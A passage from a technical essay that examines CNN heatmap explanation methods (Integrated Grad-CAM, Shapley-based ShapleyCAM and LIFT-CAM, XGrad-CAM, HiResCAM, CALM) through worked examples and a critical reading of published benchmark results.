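$$\int_0^1 \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \Big[\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}(t)\Big]\big(A^k(t) - A^k(0)\big)\Big)\,dt.$$

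The square brackets contain Grad-CAM's weight times $Z$. In practice, a sum over equally spaced brightness levels replaces the integral. The result is therefore an average of Grad-CAM heatmaps for progressively brighter copies of the image, with the black image's feature maps subtracted. Sattarzadeh and colleagues used 50 levels and found little difference between 20 and 200.

This corrects saturation only in part. Suppose the saturated channel and a second channel each have a single position, with an activation of 2 that grows in proportion to the brightness. The second channel raises the score by 0.5 per unit of activation and never saturates. Each channel then contributes 1 to the score.

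| Method | Total for the saturated channel | Total for the other channel |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the channel | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM or XGrad-CAM | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Grad-CAM | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 |

Integrated Grad-CAM makes the saturated channel visible, but only half as bright as the other one. It multiplies each gradient by $A^k(t) - A^k(0)$, the activation reached so far along the path, whereas integrated gradients multiplies it by the change in activation over that step. A saturated channel has its useful gradients early on, when its activation is still small, so Integrated Grad-CAM gives them little weight. Because of this different multiplier, Sundararajan and colleagues' guarantee that the attributions add up to the change in output doesn't carry over.

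The reported gains are mostly small. On the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007, the share of the heatmap that fell on the object rose from 55.44% with Grad-CAM to 55.94% on VGG-16, and from 60.08% to 60.41% on ResNet-50. When the network was given only the brightest 15% of pixels, its confidence fell by 47.96% instead of 49.47% on VGG-16, and by 34.49% instead of 35.80% on ResNet-50. The largest gain was in a test that selects as many of the brightest pixels as the object contains and measures the share that lie on the object. The VGG-16 score rose from 51.7% to 55.6%, but Grad-CAM++ reached 55.59% without using a path.

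Integrated Grad-CAM is slower than Grad-CAM because it needs several passes through the network. With 20 brightness levels, it took 54.8 milliseconds per image on ResNet-50, compared with 11.3 for Grad-CAM.

Integrated Grad-CAM's gains on ResNet-50 may not have much to do with saturation. If the target layer feeds the average pooling directly, the gradients of the class score are the same at every brightness level. In that case, the method just averages CAM heatmaps over brightness levels, which might help for some other reason.

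### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where several players produce a joint result and want to share it fairly. Let the players join one at a time in random order. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the result rises when that player joins. If there are $n$ players and $U(R)$ is the result that a group $R$ achieves, player $j$ gets

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{R\,\not\ni\,j}\binom{n-1}{|R|}^{-1}\big[U(R\cup\{j\}) - U(R)\big],$$

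where the sum covers every group without $j$.

This is the only rule that has all four of the following properties. A player who never changes the result gets nothing. Players with identical effects get equal shares. The shares add up to the full group's result minus the empty group's. If a game is a weighted sum of two other games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of their shares in those two games.

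XGrad-CAM's sensitivity axiom gave both duplicate dog-face channels zero because it considers removing only one channel at a time. Shapley values instead average each channel's contribution over both orders in which the two can be added. Whichever channel is added first raises the score from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* treats each position in the target layer as a player, made up of the activations of all channels at that position. A 14 × 14 layer has 196 players and about $10^{59}$ groups of players. That is too many to run the network on each one, so the paper approximates $U$.

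### From Shapley values to gradients

The simplest approximation treats the network after the target layer as linear, using the gradients at the actual activations. Setting the positions outside a group $R$ to zero then gives

$$U(R) \approx U(\text{all}) - \sum_{(a,b)\notin R}\;\sum_k g^k_{ab}A^k_{ab}.$$

When position $(i,j)$ joins, its term drops out of the sum being subtracted. The result rises by the same amount whoever is already there, so no averaging over orders is necessary:

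$$\phi_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}.$$

The Shapley argument leads to HiResCAM. Getting from there to Grad-CAM requires replacing each gradient with its channel's average, a step the argument doesn't justify. The paper instead defends averaging on the grounds that gradients can be noisy or vanish, while feature maps reliably preserve the layout of the image, so a single weight per channel keeps more of their content. It acknowledges that averaging may lose the link to Shapley values.

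That is a reasonable argument for giving each channel one weight, but not for using the plain average. XGrad-CAM also gives each channel a single weight. Before the final ReLU, its heatmap has the same total as the approximate Shapley values, while Grad-CAM's generally does not. On the last layer of a GAP network, all three heatmaps are the same after rescaling, so the theory gives no reason to prefer one of them.

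### Where second derivatives enter

A linear approximation ignores interactions between activations. Suppose the result is $U = A_1A_2$, with $A_1 = 2$ and $A_2 = 3$. The result is 6, but the gradients are 3 and 2, so gradient times activation credits each activation with 6, for a total of 12.

The paper's own method, ShapleyCAM, adds the second-order terms of the Taylor expansion, which describe how the gradients change as the activations change. The Shapley values still have a closed form. In place of the gradient, each activation now has the coefficient

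$$W^k_{ij} = g^k_{ij} - \frac12\sum_l\sum_{a,b}\frac{\partial^2 U}{\partial A^k_{ij}\,\partial A^l_{ab}}\,A^l_{ab},$$

with $g^k_{ij}$ now the gradient of $U$. ShapleyCAM averages these coefficients over each channel, just as Grad-CAM averages gradients. In the product example the coefficients are 1.5 and 1, so each player gets 3 and the total is 6, as it should be.

If $U$ is quadratic, the correction turns the gradient at the full activations into the gradient halfway between zero and the full activations. This equals the average gradient along the straight path between them, so this approximation agrees with integrated gradients computed on the feature maps with a zero baseline.

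ShapleyCAM and the exact Shapley value can differ when the function saturates. In the one-variable example, the first and second derivatives are both zero at an activation of 2, so ShapleyCAM gives the channel zero if $U$ is the class score, while the exact Shapley value is 1. ShapleyCAM's Taylor expansion uses only the derivatives at that activation, so it misses a bend in the function some distance away.

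Grad-CAM++ also uses second derivatives, but only those taken twice with respect to the same activation. Its derivation drops the mixed terms, which describe interactions between activations. In the product example, the second and third derivatives with respect to each activation are zero, so the general Grad-CAM++ formula gives 0/0. ShapleyCAM keeps the mixed terms and doesn't divide by any derivative. It needs only one extra backward pass, because software can compute the sum in the correction without storing every second derivative.

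The two methods do share a weakness in ReLU networks, where the class score has no curvature. Grad-CAM++ gets its curvature from the exponential, and ShapleyCAM gets it from the softmax, by setting

$$U = S^c + \ln P^c.$$

This target is meant to combine the strengths of its two terms. Gradients of the class score can highlight another class in the image, and gradients after the softmax can vanish, as in the axolotl photograph. But the Shapley argument gives no reason to weight the two terms equally, and a different weighting, such as $S^c + 5\ln P^c$, would generally produce a different heatmap.

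The softmax also provides little curvature. In a ReLU network with two classes and no biases, the correction is

$$\tfrac12\,P^c(1-P^c)\,(S^c - S^d)$$

times the difference between the two classes' gradients. Since the probability determines the gap between the scores, this factor never exceeds about 0.11 in size, and at a probability of 0.99 it is 0.02. That may be why the paper's benchmark scores for ShapleyCAM usually differ from Grad-CAM's by only about a tenth of a point.

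### Channels as players

Jung and Oh (2021), in *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping*, use whole channels as the players, which suits channel weights better. Repeating the linear approximation for their game gives channel $k$ a Shapley value of

$$\sum_{i,j} g^k_{ij}A^k_{ij}.$$

XGrad-CAM gives the channel exactly this total, so its weight is the channel's approximate Shapley value divided by $T_k$. That weight is therefore better justified than Grad-CAM's or Grad-CAM++'s.

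Jung and Oh's measurements seem to contradict this. They estimated the Shapley values of VGG-16's channels from 10,000 random orders, for 500 images from each of three datasets. They then compared these values with each method's weights using cosine similarity. A similarity of 1 means the weights are proportional to the Shapley values.

| Dataset | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM | Ablation-CAM | LIFT-CAM |
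|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.489 | 0.385 | 0.406 | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.404 | 0.329 | 0.327 | 0.888 | 0.918 |
| COCO | 0.441 | 0.412 | 0.350 | 0.908 | 0.924 |

Jung and Oh's own method, LIFT-CAM, compares each activation with zero and uses the average slope of each nonlinear function between the two, instead of the gradient at one end. In the saturation example that slope is 1/2, so the channel gets its full contribution of 1 from a single backward pass.

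XGrad-CAM's low score probably comes from a difference in units. A Shapley value measures a channel's whole contribution, while an XGrad-CAM weight measures its contribution per unit of activation. In a GAP network where two channels have linear weights of 1 and average activations of 10 and 1, the Shapley values are 10 and 1, but the two XGrad-CAM weights are equal. The cosine similarity between the weights and the Shapley values is only 0.77, even though XGrad-CAM gets both contributions right up to a common factor. Ablation-CAM avoids this problem because Jung and Oh use a version that doesn't divide by $T_k$.

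A fairer test would multiply each weight by $T_k$ before comparing. Jung and Oh don't report such a test, but XGrad-CAM would probably do well. In the earlier axiom test on VGG-16, XGrad-CAM's totals came close to the score drops, and the high similarity for Ablation-CAM shows that those drops are nearly proportional to the Shapley values.

The same mismatch affects LIFT-CAM's heatmaps. Jung and Oh prove that the method finds the exact Shapley values if the layers after the target layer are linear. But they use these values as channel weights, so a channel's activation counts twice, once in the weight and again in the feature map. In the example with averages of 10 and 1, LIFT-CAM's weights are in the ratio 10 to 1, while CAM's are equal. The heatmaps' totals are therefore no longer the Shapley values, though the heatmaps may still be good.

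### XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM

With channels as players, the linear approximation leads to XGrad-CAM's totals, and with positions as players it leads to HiResCAM. The two heatmaps share a total before the final ReLU but not its placement, and XGrad-CAM's can even be brightest where the channel lowers the score. Here is one channel with four positions:

| Position | Activation | Gradient | HiResCAM | XGrad-CAM |
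|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | −2 | 2.4 |
| Total | 10 | | 6 | 6 |

XGrad-CAM's weight is 6/10, and its map is brightest at the fourth position, where the activation is largest. No other channel weight would help, because a single weight can only scale the activation column or reverse its sign.

Draelos and Carin show why the placement can matter in medicine. Grad-CAM also spreads each channel's contribution across locations in proportion to activation, and in their chest scans it highlighted the heart and the body wall for two lung abnormalities. HiResCAM showed that the network had used the lungs.

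### Is CAM a sound standard?

The main argument for Grad-CAM is that it agrees with CAM on GAP networks, as XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM also do. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) argue in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that CAM itself fails three axioms.

One is completeness, another name for conservation. Kim and colleagues take the network's output to be the softmax probability, and the values in a rescaled CAM heatmap don't add up to it. Another is sensitivity, which here means that a position should be zero in the heatmap if and only if it has no effect on the output. In the first worked example, the map was 6, 3 / 1, 2 before rescaling and 1, 0.4 / 0, 0.2 after. The bottom-left position contributes to the class score but ends up at zero because it has the smallest value.

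These two failures come largely from the ReLU and the rescaling, so they provide little evidence about the weights. Before those steps, CAM divides the class score exactly among the positions.

Implementation invariance, which requires two networks with the same outputs to have the same heatmaps, is more troublesome. Kim and colleagues point out that adding a constant to every class's map leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but can change the heatmap. Min-max rescaling can remove the constant if no ReLU has cut off part of the map first.

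A variation on their argument applies directly to the weights. If the linear layer's fur weight in the worked example is raised by 3 for every class, all class scores rise by the same amount, so the network's probabilities stay the same for every image. But the weights for "dog" change from (2, 1) to (2, 4), and the peak of the heatmap moves from the face to the fur.

Grad-CAM, XGrad-CAM and HiResCAM all inherit this problem, precisely because they match CAM. Grad-CAM++ doesn't match CAM, but its weights change too. Gradients taken after the softmax don't have the problem, since anything that all classes share cancels out, but they don't reproduce CAM's weights. **So a rule can't both match CAM on every GAP network and depend only on the network's probabilities.**

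The ambiguity is probably smaller in practice than the example suggests. With cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the updates to a channel's linear weights add up to zero over the classes, so they don't change the average of those weights. Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, which shrinks that average. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce the one among the equivalent networks in which each channel's weights average about zero across classes. One could also reply that CAM explains the class score, not the probability, and that the two networks have different class scores.

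Matching CAM is a weak test of a weighting rule. It shows that the rule divides the class score sensibly when the score is linear in the feature maps, but not that the rule is right for VGG-16, where the score is nonlinear.

Kim and colleagues' alternative, CALM, changes the network so that the heatmap is part of the prediction. One branch estimates the probability $q_{ij}$ that the decisive cue is at position $(i,j)$, and another estimates the class probabilities $P^c_{ij}$ given that position. The prediction is

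$$P^c = \sum_{i,j} q_{ij}\,P^c_{ij},$$

and the heatmap consists of the terms of this sum. Its values add up to the class probability by construction, and each has a plain meaning: the probability that the cue is there and the class is $c$. The price is a new training procedure and some loss of classification accuracy, so CALM, like the original CAM, can't explain a VGG-16 that someone has already trained.

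## Which weighting does better in tests?

No weighting rule consistently does best. In its inventors' tests, Grad-CAM++ scored much better than Grad-CAM on AlexNet and VGG-16 but only slightly better on ResNet-50. In a 2025 benchmark on 12 networks, Grad-CAM mostly did slightly better than Grad-CAM++. XGrad-CAM did a little better than Grad-CAM in two tests on VGG-16, and much worse in a test where the target layer's activations could be negative.

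### The Grad-CAM++ benchmarks

As in their experiment with negative gradients, Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiply each image by its heatmap and feed the darkened result back to the network. Let $Y_i$ be the network's confidence (its softmax probability) in the predicted class for the full image $i$, and $O_i$ its confidence for the darkened one. They use three measures:

- **Average drop** is the mean percentage by which confidence falls, with increases counted as zero: $\frac{100}{N}\sum_i \max(0,\,Y_i - O_i)/Y_i$. A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%, and so does a fall from 0.1 to 0.05. Lower is better.
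- **Increase in confidence** is the percentage of images for which $O_i$ is higher than $Y_i$. Higher is better.
- **Win rate** is the percentage of images on which one method's drop is smaller than the other's.

The table gives their results for three networks, with all figures in percent.

| Network and images | Average drop, Grad-CAM | Average drop, Grad-CAM++ | Increase, Grad-CAM | Increase, Grad-CAM++ | Win rate, Grad-CAM++ |
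|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 82.86 | 62.75 | 3.16 | 8.24 | 86.56 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 46.56 | 36.84 | 13.42 | 17.05 | 70.72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 30.36 | 28.90 | 22.11 | 22.16 | 60.51 |
| AlexNet, VOC 2007 | 45.82 | 29.16 | 14.38 | 19.76 | 72.79 |
| VGG-16, VOC 2007 | 28.54 | 19.53 | 21.43 | 18.96 | 61.47 |
| ResNet-50, VOC 2007 | 20.86 | 16.19 | 21.99 | 19.52 | 58.61 |

On ImageNet, the gap in average drop between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ shrinks from 20 percentage points on AlexNet to 10 on VGG-16 and 1.5 on ResNet-50. This is roughly what one would expect from the algebra, because ResNet-50 ends in average pooling. Footprints therefore don't distort Grad-CAM's weights in its last layer, and Grad-CAM++ does little there except drop the channels with negative weights. Accuracy could also play a part. Chattopadhyay and colleagues observe that the average drop is lower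 for more accurate networks, whichever method makes the heatmap, so there is less room for a gap on ResNet-50.

On VOC, the measures disagree for VGG-16 and ResNet-50. Grad-CAM++ has the lower average drop, but confidence rises more often with Grad-CAM. A heatmap that hides more of the image will sometimes remove a distraction and sometimes remove something the network needs, and average drop ignores the first effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the VOC results as further support for Grad-CAM++, although increase in confidence favours Grad-CAM on two of the three networks. (There is also a slip in the win rates for VGG-16 on VOC. The paper gives Grad-CAM 39.44%, which together with 61.47% makes more than 100%.)

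They also tried using heatmaps to train a small network, penalising differences between its heatmaps and those of a larger teacher network. On CIFAR-10, the small network's test error was 6.74% with Grad-CAM++ heatmaps, 6.86% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 6.78% with no heatmaps. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the gap between Grad-CAM++ and Grad-CAM was 12 images, which could easily be luck.

The biggest gap was in a test on 3,000 sports video clips, where the average drop was 59.79% with Grad-CAM++ and 95.26% with Grad-CAM. A drop of 95% means that the network could barely recognise the action. Either Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong places or its maps were so dark that little of the video remained visible, but the average drop doesn't show which.

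### Do brighter heatmaps score better?

A heatmap can score well on average drop without explaining anything. If its value is 1 everywhere, multiplying the image by it leaves the image unchanged, so the average drop is zero, a perfect score. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* describes a deliberately useless method, Fake-CAM, which gives the same weight to all pixels except one and gets almost perfect scores on average drop and increase in confidence.

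Smaller changes in brightness can also affect the average drop. Taking the square root of every value in a rescaled heatmap keeps the peak at 1 and the pixels in the same order, but it raises 0.25 to 0.5 and 0.04 to 0.2. More of the image is then visible, so the average drop would probably fall.

This is a problem for the comparison because Grad-CAM++ tends to produce brighter maps. When activations are non-negative, Grad-CAM++ never subtracts a channel, while Grad-CAM does.

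To check whether Grad-CAM++ wins because its maps are larger, Chattopadhyay and colleagues blacked out a fixed share of each image's pixels, choosing those with the lowest heatmap values, and left the rest at full brightness. They varied the share from 0 to 1 and plotted how much of the model's original confidence remained. At every share, Grad-CAM++ did at least as well as Grad-CAM.

This is a better test than average drop because each pixel is either fully visible or gone, and the methods should reveal equal areas, provided the threshold is a quantile of the whole heatmap. The paper refers to the quantile of "each explanation region's pixel values". If that means only the non-zero pixels, a method with a larger non-zero region still reveals more of the image. The results appear only as a graph, so it is hard to say how much of the 10-point gap on VGG-16 remains in this test.

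### Overlap with boxes

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the boxes that people had drawn around objects in PASCAL VOC 2012. They rescaled each heatmap to the range from 0 to 1, kept the pixels above a threshold $\delta$, and calculated

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{kept pixels inside the boxes}}{\text{area of the boxes} + \text{kept pixels outside the boxes}}.$$

A score of 1 would mean the kept pixels fill the boxes exactly. The test used a VGG-16 fine-tuned on the dataset and included only images with a box for at least one of the network's top five classes.

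| Threshold | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

With no threshold, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ perform almost equally well. Grad-CAM++ gains an advantage as the threshold rises, which Chattopadhyay and colleagues attribute to the lower intensity of Grad-CAM's maps.

But intensity is easy to change. If we take the square root of Grad-CAM's values, the pixels above 0.5 are the ones that used to be above 0.25. Grad-CAM's overlap at a threshold of 0.5 then rises from 0.16 to 0.28, exactly the same as that of Grad-CAM++. **The largest gap in the table disappears without any change to the channel weights.**

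Comparing each method at its own best threshold is fairer. Among the three thresholds tested, the best score is 0.38 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM++ still leads, but by less than half its lead at a threshold of 0.5. Grad-CAM might do better at a threshold between 0 and 0.25.

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* leaves out box overlap on the grounds that it measures localization, not explanation. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate heatmap should highlight the water outside the box, so it will get a low score.

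### The trust study

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested which heatmaps people prefer, using 250 ImageNet images, 50 from each of five classes. For each image, 13 people with no knowledge of deep learning saw one picture made with Grad-CAM and one made with Grad-CAM++, without knowing which was which. They knew the class and picked the picture that better described the object, or answered "same".

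Each image was worth one point, divided according to the answers. Grad-CAM++ received 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23. People preferred Grad-CAM++ about twice as often as Grad-CAM, and saw no difference in a third of cases.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the network. But their participants judged how well a picture showed the object, and had no way of knowing what the network had used. Crowd workers in Draelos and Carin's study also preferred Grad-CAM's smooth maps to HiResCAM's, on networks where HiResCAM provably shows the locations the network used. The five classes in the Grad-CAM++ study were ones VGG-16 classifies unusually well, so that study can't show which method would help someone notice that a network is wrong.

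### XGrad-CAM's masking test

Fu and colleagues reversed the procedure. Instead of keeping the bright parts of an image, they removed them and measured how far the confidence fell, so a higher number is better. They selected the brightest 20% of each heatmap and replaced each selected pixel $x$ with

$$(1-m)\,x + m\,\mu,$$

where $m$ is the heatmap's value at that pixel and $\mu$ is the average colour used to normalise the input. The confidence drop is the average of $(P - \tilde P)/P$, where $P$ is the confidence before masking and $\tilde P$ the confidence after it. The average includes increases as negative drops.

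The table gives the results for VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set, along with the time per image on an Nvidia Titan Xp.

| Method | Confidence drop | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.469 | 0.021 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.484 | 0.735 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.491 | 0.021 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.494 | 0.022 |

XGrad-CAM does 2.2 percentage points better than Grad-CAM and about as well as Grad-CAM++. It also does slightly better than Ablation-CAM, the much slower method it approximates.

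The test fixes the masked area at 20% but not the strength of the masking. A pixel with a heatmap value of 0.6 keeps 40% of its content, while a pixel with a value of 1 loses everything. If two methods select the same pixels, the one with the brighter map removes more and can get a larger drop. Taking square roots would probably help here as well. Brighter maps may account for some of Grad-CAM++'s lead over Grad-CAM, and possibly some of XGrad-CAM's.

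The three gradient rules run at about the same speed. Each needs one forward and one backward pass, and computing the weights from the gradients takes almost no time by comparison.

### A benchmark on 12 networks

The 2025 and 2026 comparisons below also come from papers that introduce new methods and use the older ones as baselines. The researchers had an obvious interest in beating the baselines, but little stake in how the baselines ranked against each other. The main risk is that a baseline did badly because of how they set it up.

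*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* tests the methods on 12 networks and all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using heatmaps for the predicted class. Besides average drop and increase in confidence, it measures deletion drop, the average fall in confidence when the image is multiplied by one minus the heatmap. A higher deletion drop is better. The paper also reports the heatmap's average brightness, which it calls "complexity", so we can check whether a method scores better because its heatmaps are brighter.

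VGG-16 is the only network in the main comparison on which all three rules differ. The figures are percentages, and the last row uses random channel weights between −1 and 1.

| Method | Average drop | Increase in confidence | Deletion drop | Average brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.67 | 29.99 | 38.68 | 30.06 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 22.44 | 26.65 | 38.00 | 31.90 |
| XGrad-CAM | 20.42 | 32.51 | 40.24 | 30.98 |
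| Random weights | 72.39 | 4.64 | 15.07 | 16.84 |

XGrad-CAM does best of the three on every measure of confidence. Its maps are less than one percentage point brighter than Grad-CAM's and darker than Grad-CAM++'s, so brightness is unlikely to explain the result. It beats Grad-CAM by 1.6 points in deletion drop, close to the 2.2 points Fu and colleagues found in their own test. This is fairly good evidence that XGrad-CAM's weights are slightly better than Grad-CAM's on VGG-16.

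Random weights do far worse than any of the three rules, though their darker maps account for part of the gap.

Grad-CAM++ loses nearly all of its advantage over Grad-CAM in this test. Its average drop on VGG-16 is only 0.2 points lower than Grad-CAM's, compared with 9.7 points lower in its inventors' test. Across the 12 networks, Grad-CAM has the better average drop on 10, the better increase in confidence on 11 and the better deletion drop on 10. Most of the differences are small. On ResNet-50, the average drop is 13.84% for Grad-CAM and 14.27% for Grad-CAM++, even though Grad-CAM++ has the brighter maps. The largest gap is on EfficientNet-B0, whose activations can be slightly negative. The average drop there is 24.95% for Grad-CAM and 30.42% for Grad-CAM++.

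Unlike the original benchmark, this one takes gradients of $S^c + \ln P^c$, the target that ShapleyCAM uses, rather than of the class score alone. On ResNet-18, this change lowers Grad-CAM's average drop from 30.20% to 18.73% and raises the average brightness from 27.58% to 38.84%. Replacing Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on the same network changes the average drop by only 1.13 points, about a tenth as much as changing the target.

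All these figures concern the class that the network predicted, which is usually the main object in the picture. A method can therefore do well by highlighting whatever is in the foreground. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* shows the problem with a photograph of a cat and a boxer dog. ResNet-18's least likely class for this photograph is the yellow lady's slipper, an orchid. In the heatmap for the orchid, Grad-CAM++ still highlights the animals, while Grad-CAM highlights essentially nothing.

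### One network, four sets of results

The same paper repeats its tests with a different target layer, the output of the last convolution before normalization and the ReLU. With this layer, XGrad-CAM does much worse than Grad-CAM on ResNets. Its average drop is 48.36% on ResNet-18, compared with 20.03% for Grad-CAM, and 33.37% on ResNet-152, compared with 14.11%.

This is expected because the raw output contains negative numbers, and XGrad-CAM divides by the sum of the activations, so its weights become unstable when positive and negative activations nearly cancel. Grad-CAM doesn't divide by the activations and loses only a few points.

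*One Size Doesn't Fit All* (November 2026) also uses the "final convolutional layer", with 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images. The table lists the average drops for ResNet-50 on ImageNet from all three papers.

| Test | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhyay and colleagues | 30.36 | 28.90 | not tested |
| *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, layer before pooling | 13.84 | 14.27 | 13.84 (same as Grad-CAM) |
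| *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, raw convolution output | 16.91 | 21.52 | 40.03 |
| *One Size Doesn't Fit All* | 54.11 | 41.20 | 64.94 |

Every row uses the same network architecture, dataset and measure, yet Grad-CAM's average drop ranges from 14% to 54%. Grad-CAM++ does better than Grad-CAM in two rows and worse in the other two. Sampling error can't explain the contradiction, since the standard errors in *One Size Doesn't Fit All* are below 2 points and the gap between Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ is 13 points. Details of the set-up, such as the target layer and the score, evidently matter more than the weighting rule.

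The last row also can't come from the layer that feeds the average pooling, because Grad-CAM and XGrad-CAM would have the same score there. If *One Size Doesn't Fit All* used the raw output of the convolution, that would explain why their scores differ and why XGrad-CAM comes last.

### Measures that ignore brightness

*One Size Doesn't Fit All* also reports insertion and deletion scores, which depend only on the order of the pixels by brightness in the heatmap, so taking square roots of the heatmap wouldn't change them. Insertion usually starts from a blurred image, restores the pixels from brightest to darkest, and measures the area under the curve of the network's confidence. Deletion removes the pixels in the same order. A good heatmap has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

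| Network and images | Measure | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | XGrad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Average drop | 52.8 | 38.9 | 59.0 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Insertion | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.444 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | Deletion | 0.097 | 0.094 | 0.184 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Average drop | 54.1 | 41.2 | 64.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Insertion | 0.508 | 0.506 | 0.498 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Deletion | 0.093 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
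| ResNet-50, Oxford Flowers | Average drop | 33.0 | 46.4 | 62.6 |
| ResNet-50, Oxford Flowers | Insertion | 0.513 | 0.539 | 0.492 |
| ResNet-50, Oxford Flowers | Deletion | 0.259 | 0.248 | 0.318 |

The standard errors are about 0.012 to 0.015 for insertion and 0.004 to 0.008 for deletion.

For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Grad-CAM++ does much better on average drop, no better on insertion, and clearly worse on deletion. We would expect this if its lead on average drop came from brighter maps and not from a better ranking of positions. For DenseNet-121, however, Grad-CAM++ is well ahead on insertion and level on deletion, so it seems to rank positions better there.

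On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ had a lower average drop than Grad-CAM on ImageNet, but Grad-CAM has by far the lower average drop on Oxford Flowers, a dataset of 102 similar-looking kinds of flower. The ranking of the two methods can therefore reverse even when the same people run the same type of network.

The paper also compares Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ on vision transformers. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM has the better insertion score (0.628 against 0.525) and Grad-CAM++ has the better deletion score (0.541 against 0.585). These results are hard to interpret. The paper takes its features from the output of the last block and leaves out the class token, an extra element that collects information for the classifier. But in the standard ViT-B/16 the classifier uses only that token, so the gradients at all the other elements of that output are zero and both heatmaps would be blank. The tested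 network must have pooled the other elements, or the features must have come from an earlier point in the network.

### Stability under noise

He, Pan and Yao (2025), in *CF-CAM*, used a ResNet-50 that detects tuberculosis in chest X-rays with 87.8% accuracy. Their main comparison includes Grad-CAM++, which had an average drop of 29.85%, but not Grad-CAM or XGrad-CAM. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ only on stability, by adding random noise to the gradients and measuring how similar the heatmap remained to the original, on a scale where 1 means identical.

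As the standard deviation of the noise increased from 1 to 10, the similarity fell from about 0.8 to 0.65 for Grad-CAM++ and stayed around 0.2 for Grad-CAM. He and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ is more robust to noise.

This kind of robustness is probably not a virtue. Gradients in the last layer of a ResNet-50 are usually far smaller than 1, so noise of this size is probably much larger than they are. Grad-CAM then gives about half the channels a negative weight at random, and its heatmap changes completely. Grad-CAM++ discards the negative noise and gives most channels a positive weight, so its heatmap looks like a sum of all the feature maps, whatever the gradients are. A method that ignored the gradients would get a perfect score of 1, but its heatmap would be the same for "tuberculosis" and "normal".

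### Several objects of the same class

A main selling point of Grad-CAM++ was better heatmaps for images with several instances of one class. Chattopadhyay and colleagues support this claim with pictures, not measurements. In images of several dogs, for example, the Grad-CAM++ heatmap covers all the dogs and Grad-CAM's covers only some. They give similar examples for AlexNet and ResNet-50.

The box-overlap test doesn't settle the question, because it treats all the boxes for a class as one region and doesn't separate images with one object from images with several. Suppose an image shows three dogs, with boxes of 60, 20 and 20 pixels. A heatmap that fills the largest box and misses the other two dogs gets an overlap of 0.6, while one that covers half of each box gets 0.5, even though it finds all three dogs.

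*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* also compares the methods using example heatmaps, from VGG-16 on three randomly selected images. It reports that Grad-CAM struggled to find all the objects, while Grad-CAM++ and XGrad-CAM produced "relatively chaotic explanations". HiResCAM, which has no single weight per channel, found them all. These heatmaps come from the raw output of the last convolution, which is a bad choice for XGrad-CAM, so they give little evidence of how it would do on the usual layer.

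In the layer before average pooling, Grad-CAM's weights don't depend on a channel's footprint. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say Grad-CAM misses dogs in their ResNet-50 examples because channels with small footprints get small weights. If those examples use that layer, footprint can't explain the difference, and Grad-CAM++ probably finds the extra dogs because it drops the channels with negative weights.

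A direct test would be simple to run on any dataset with a separate box for each object. For each image, one could keep the same number of brightest pixels for every method and count the boxes that contain at least one of them. If the footprint explanation is right, then on VGG-16 the advantage of Grad-CAM++ should grow with the number of dogs, and on the last layer of a ResNet it should have no advantage over positive-gradient Grad-CAM.
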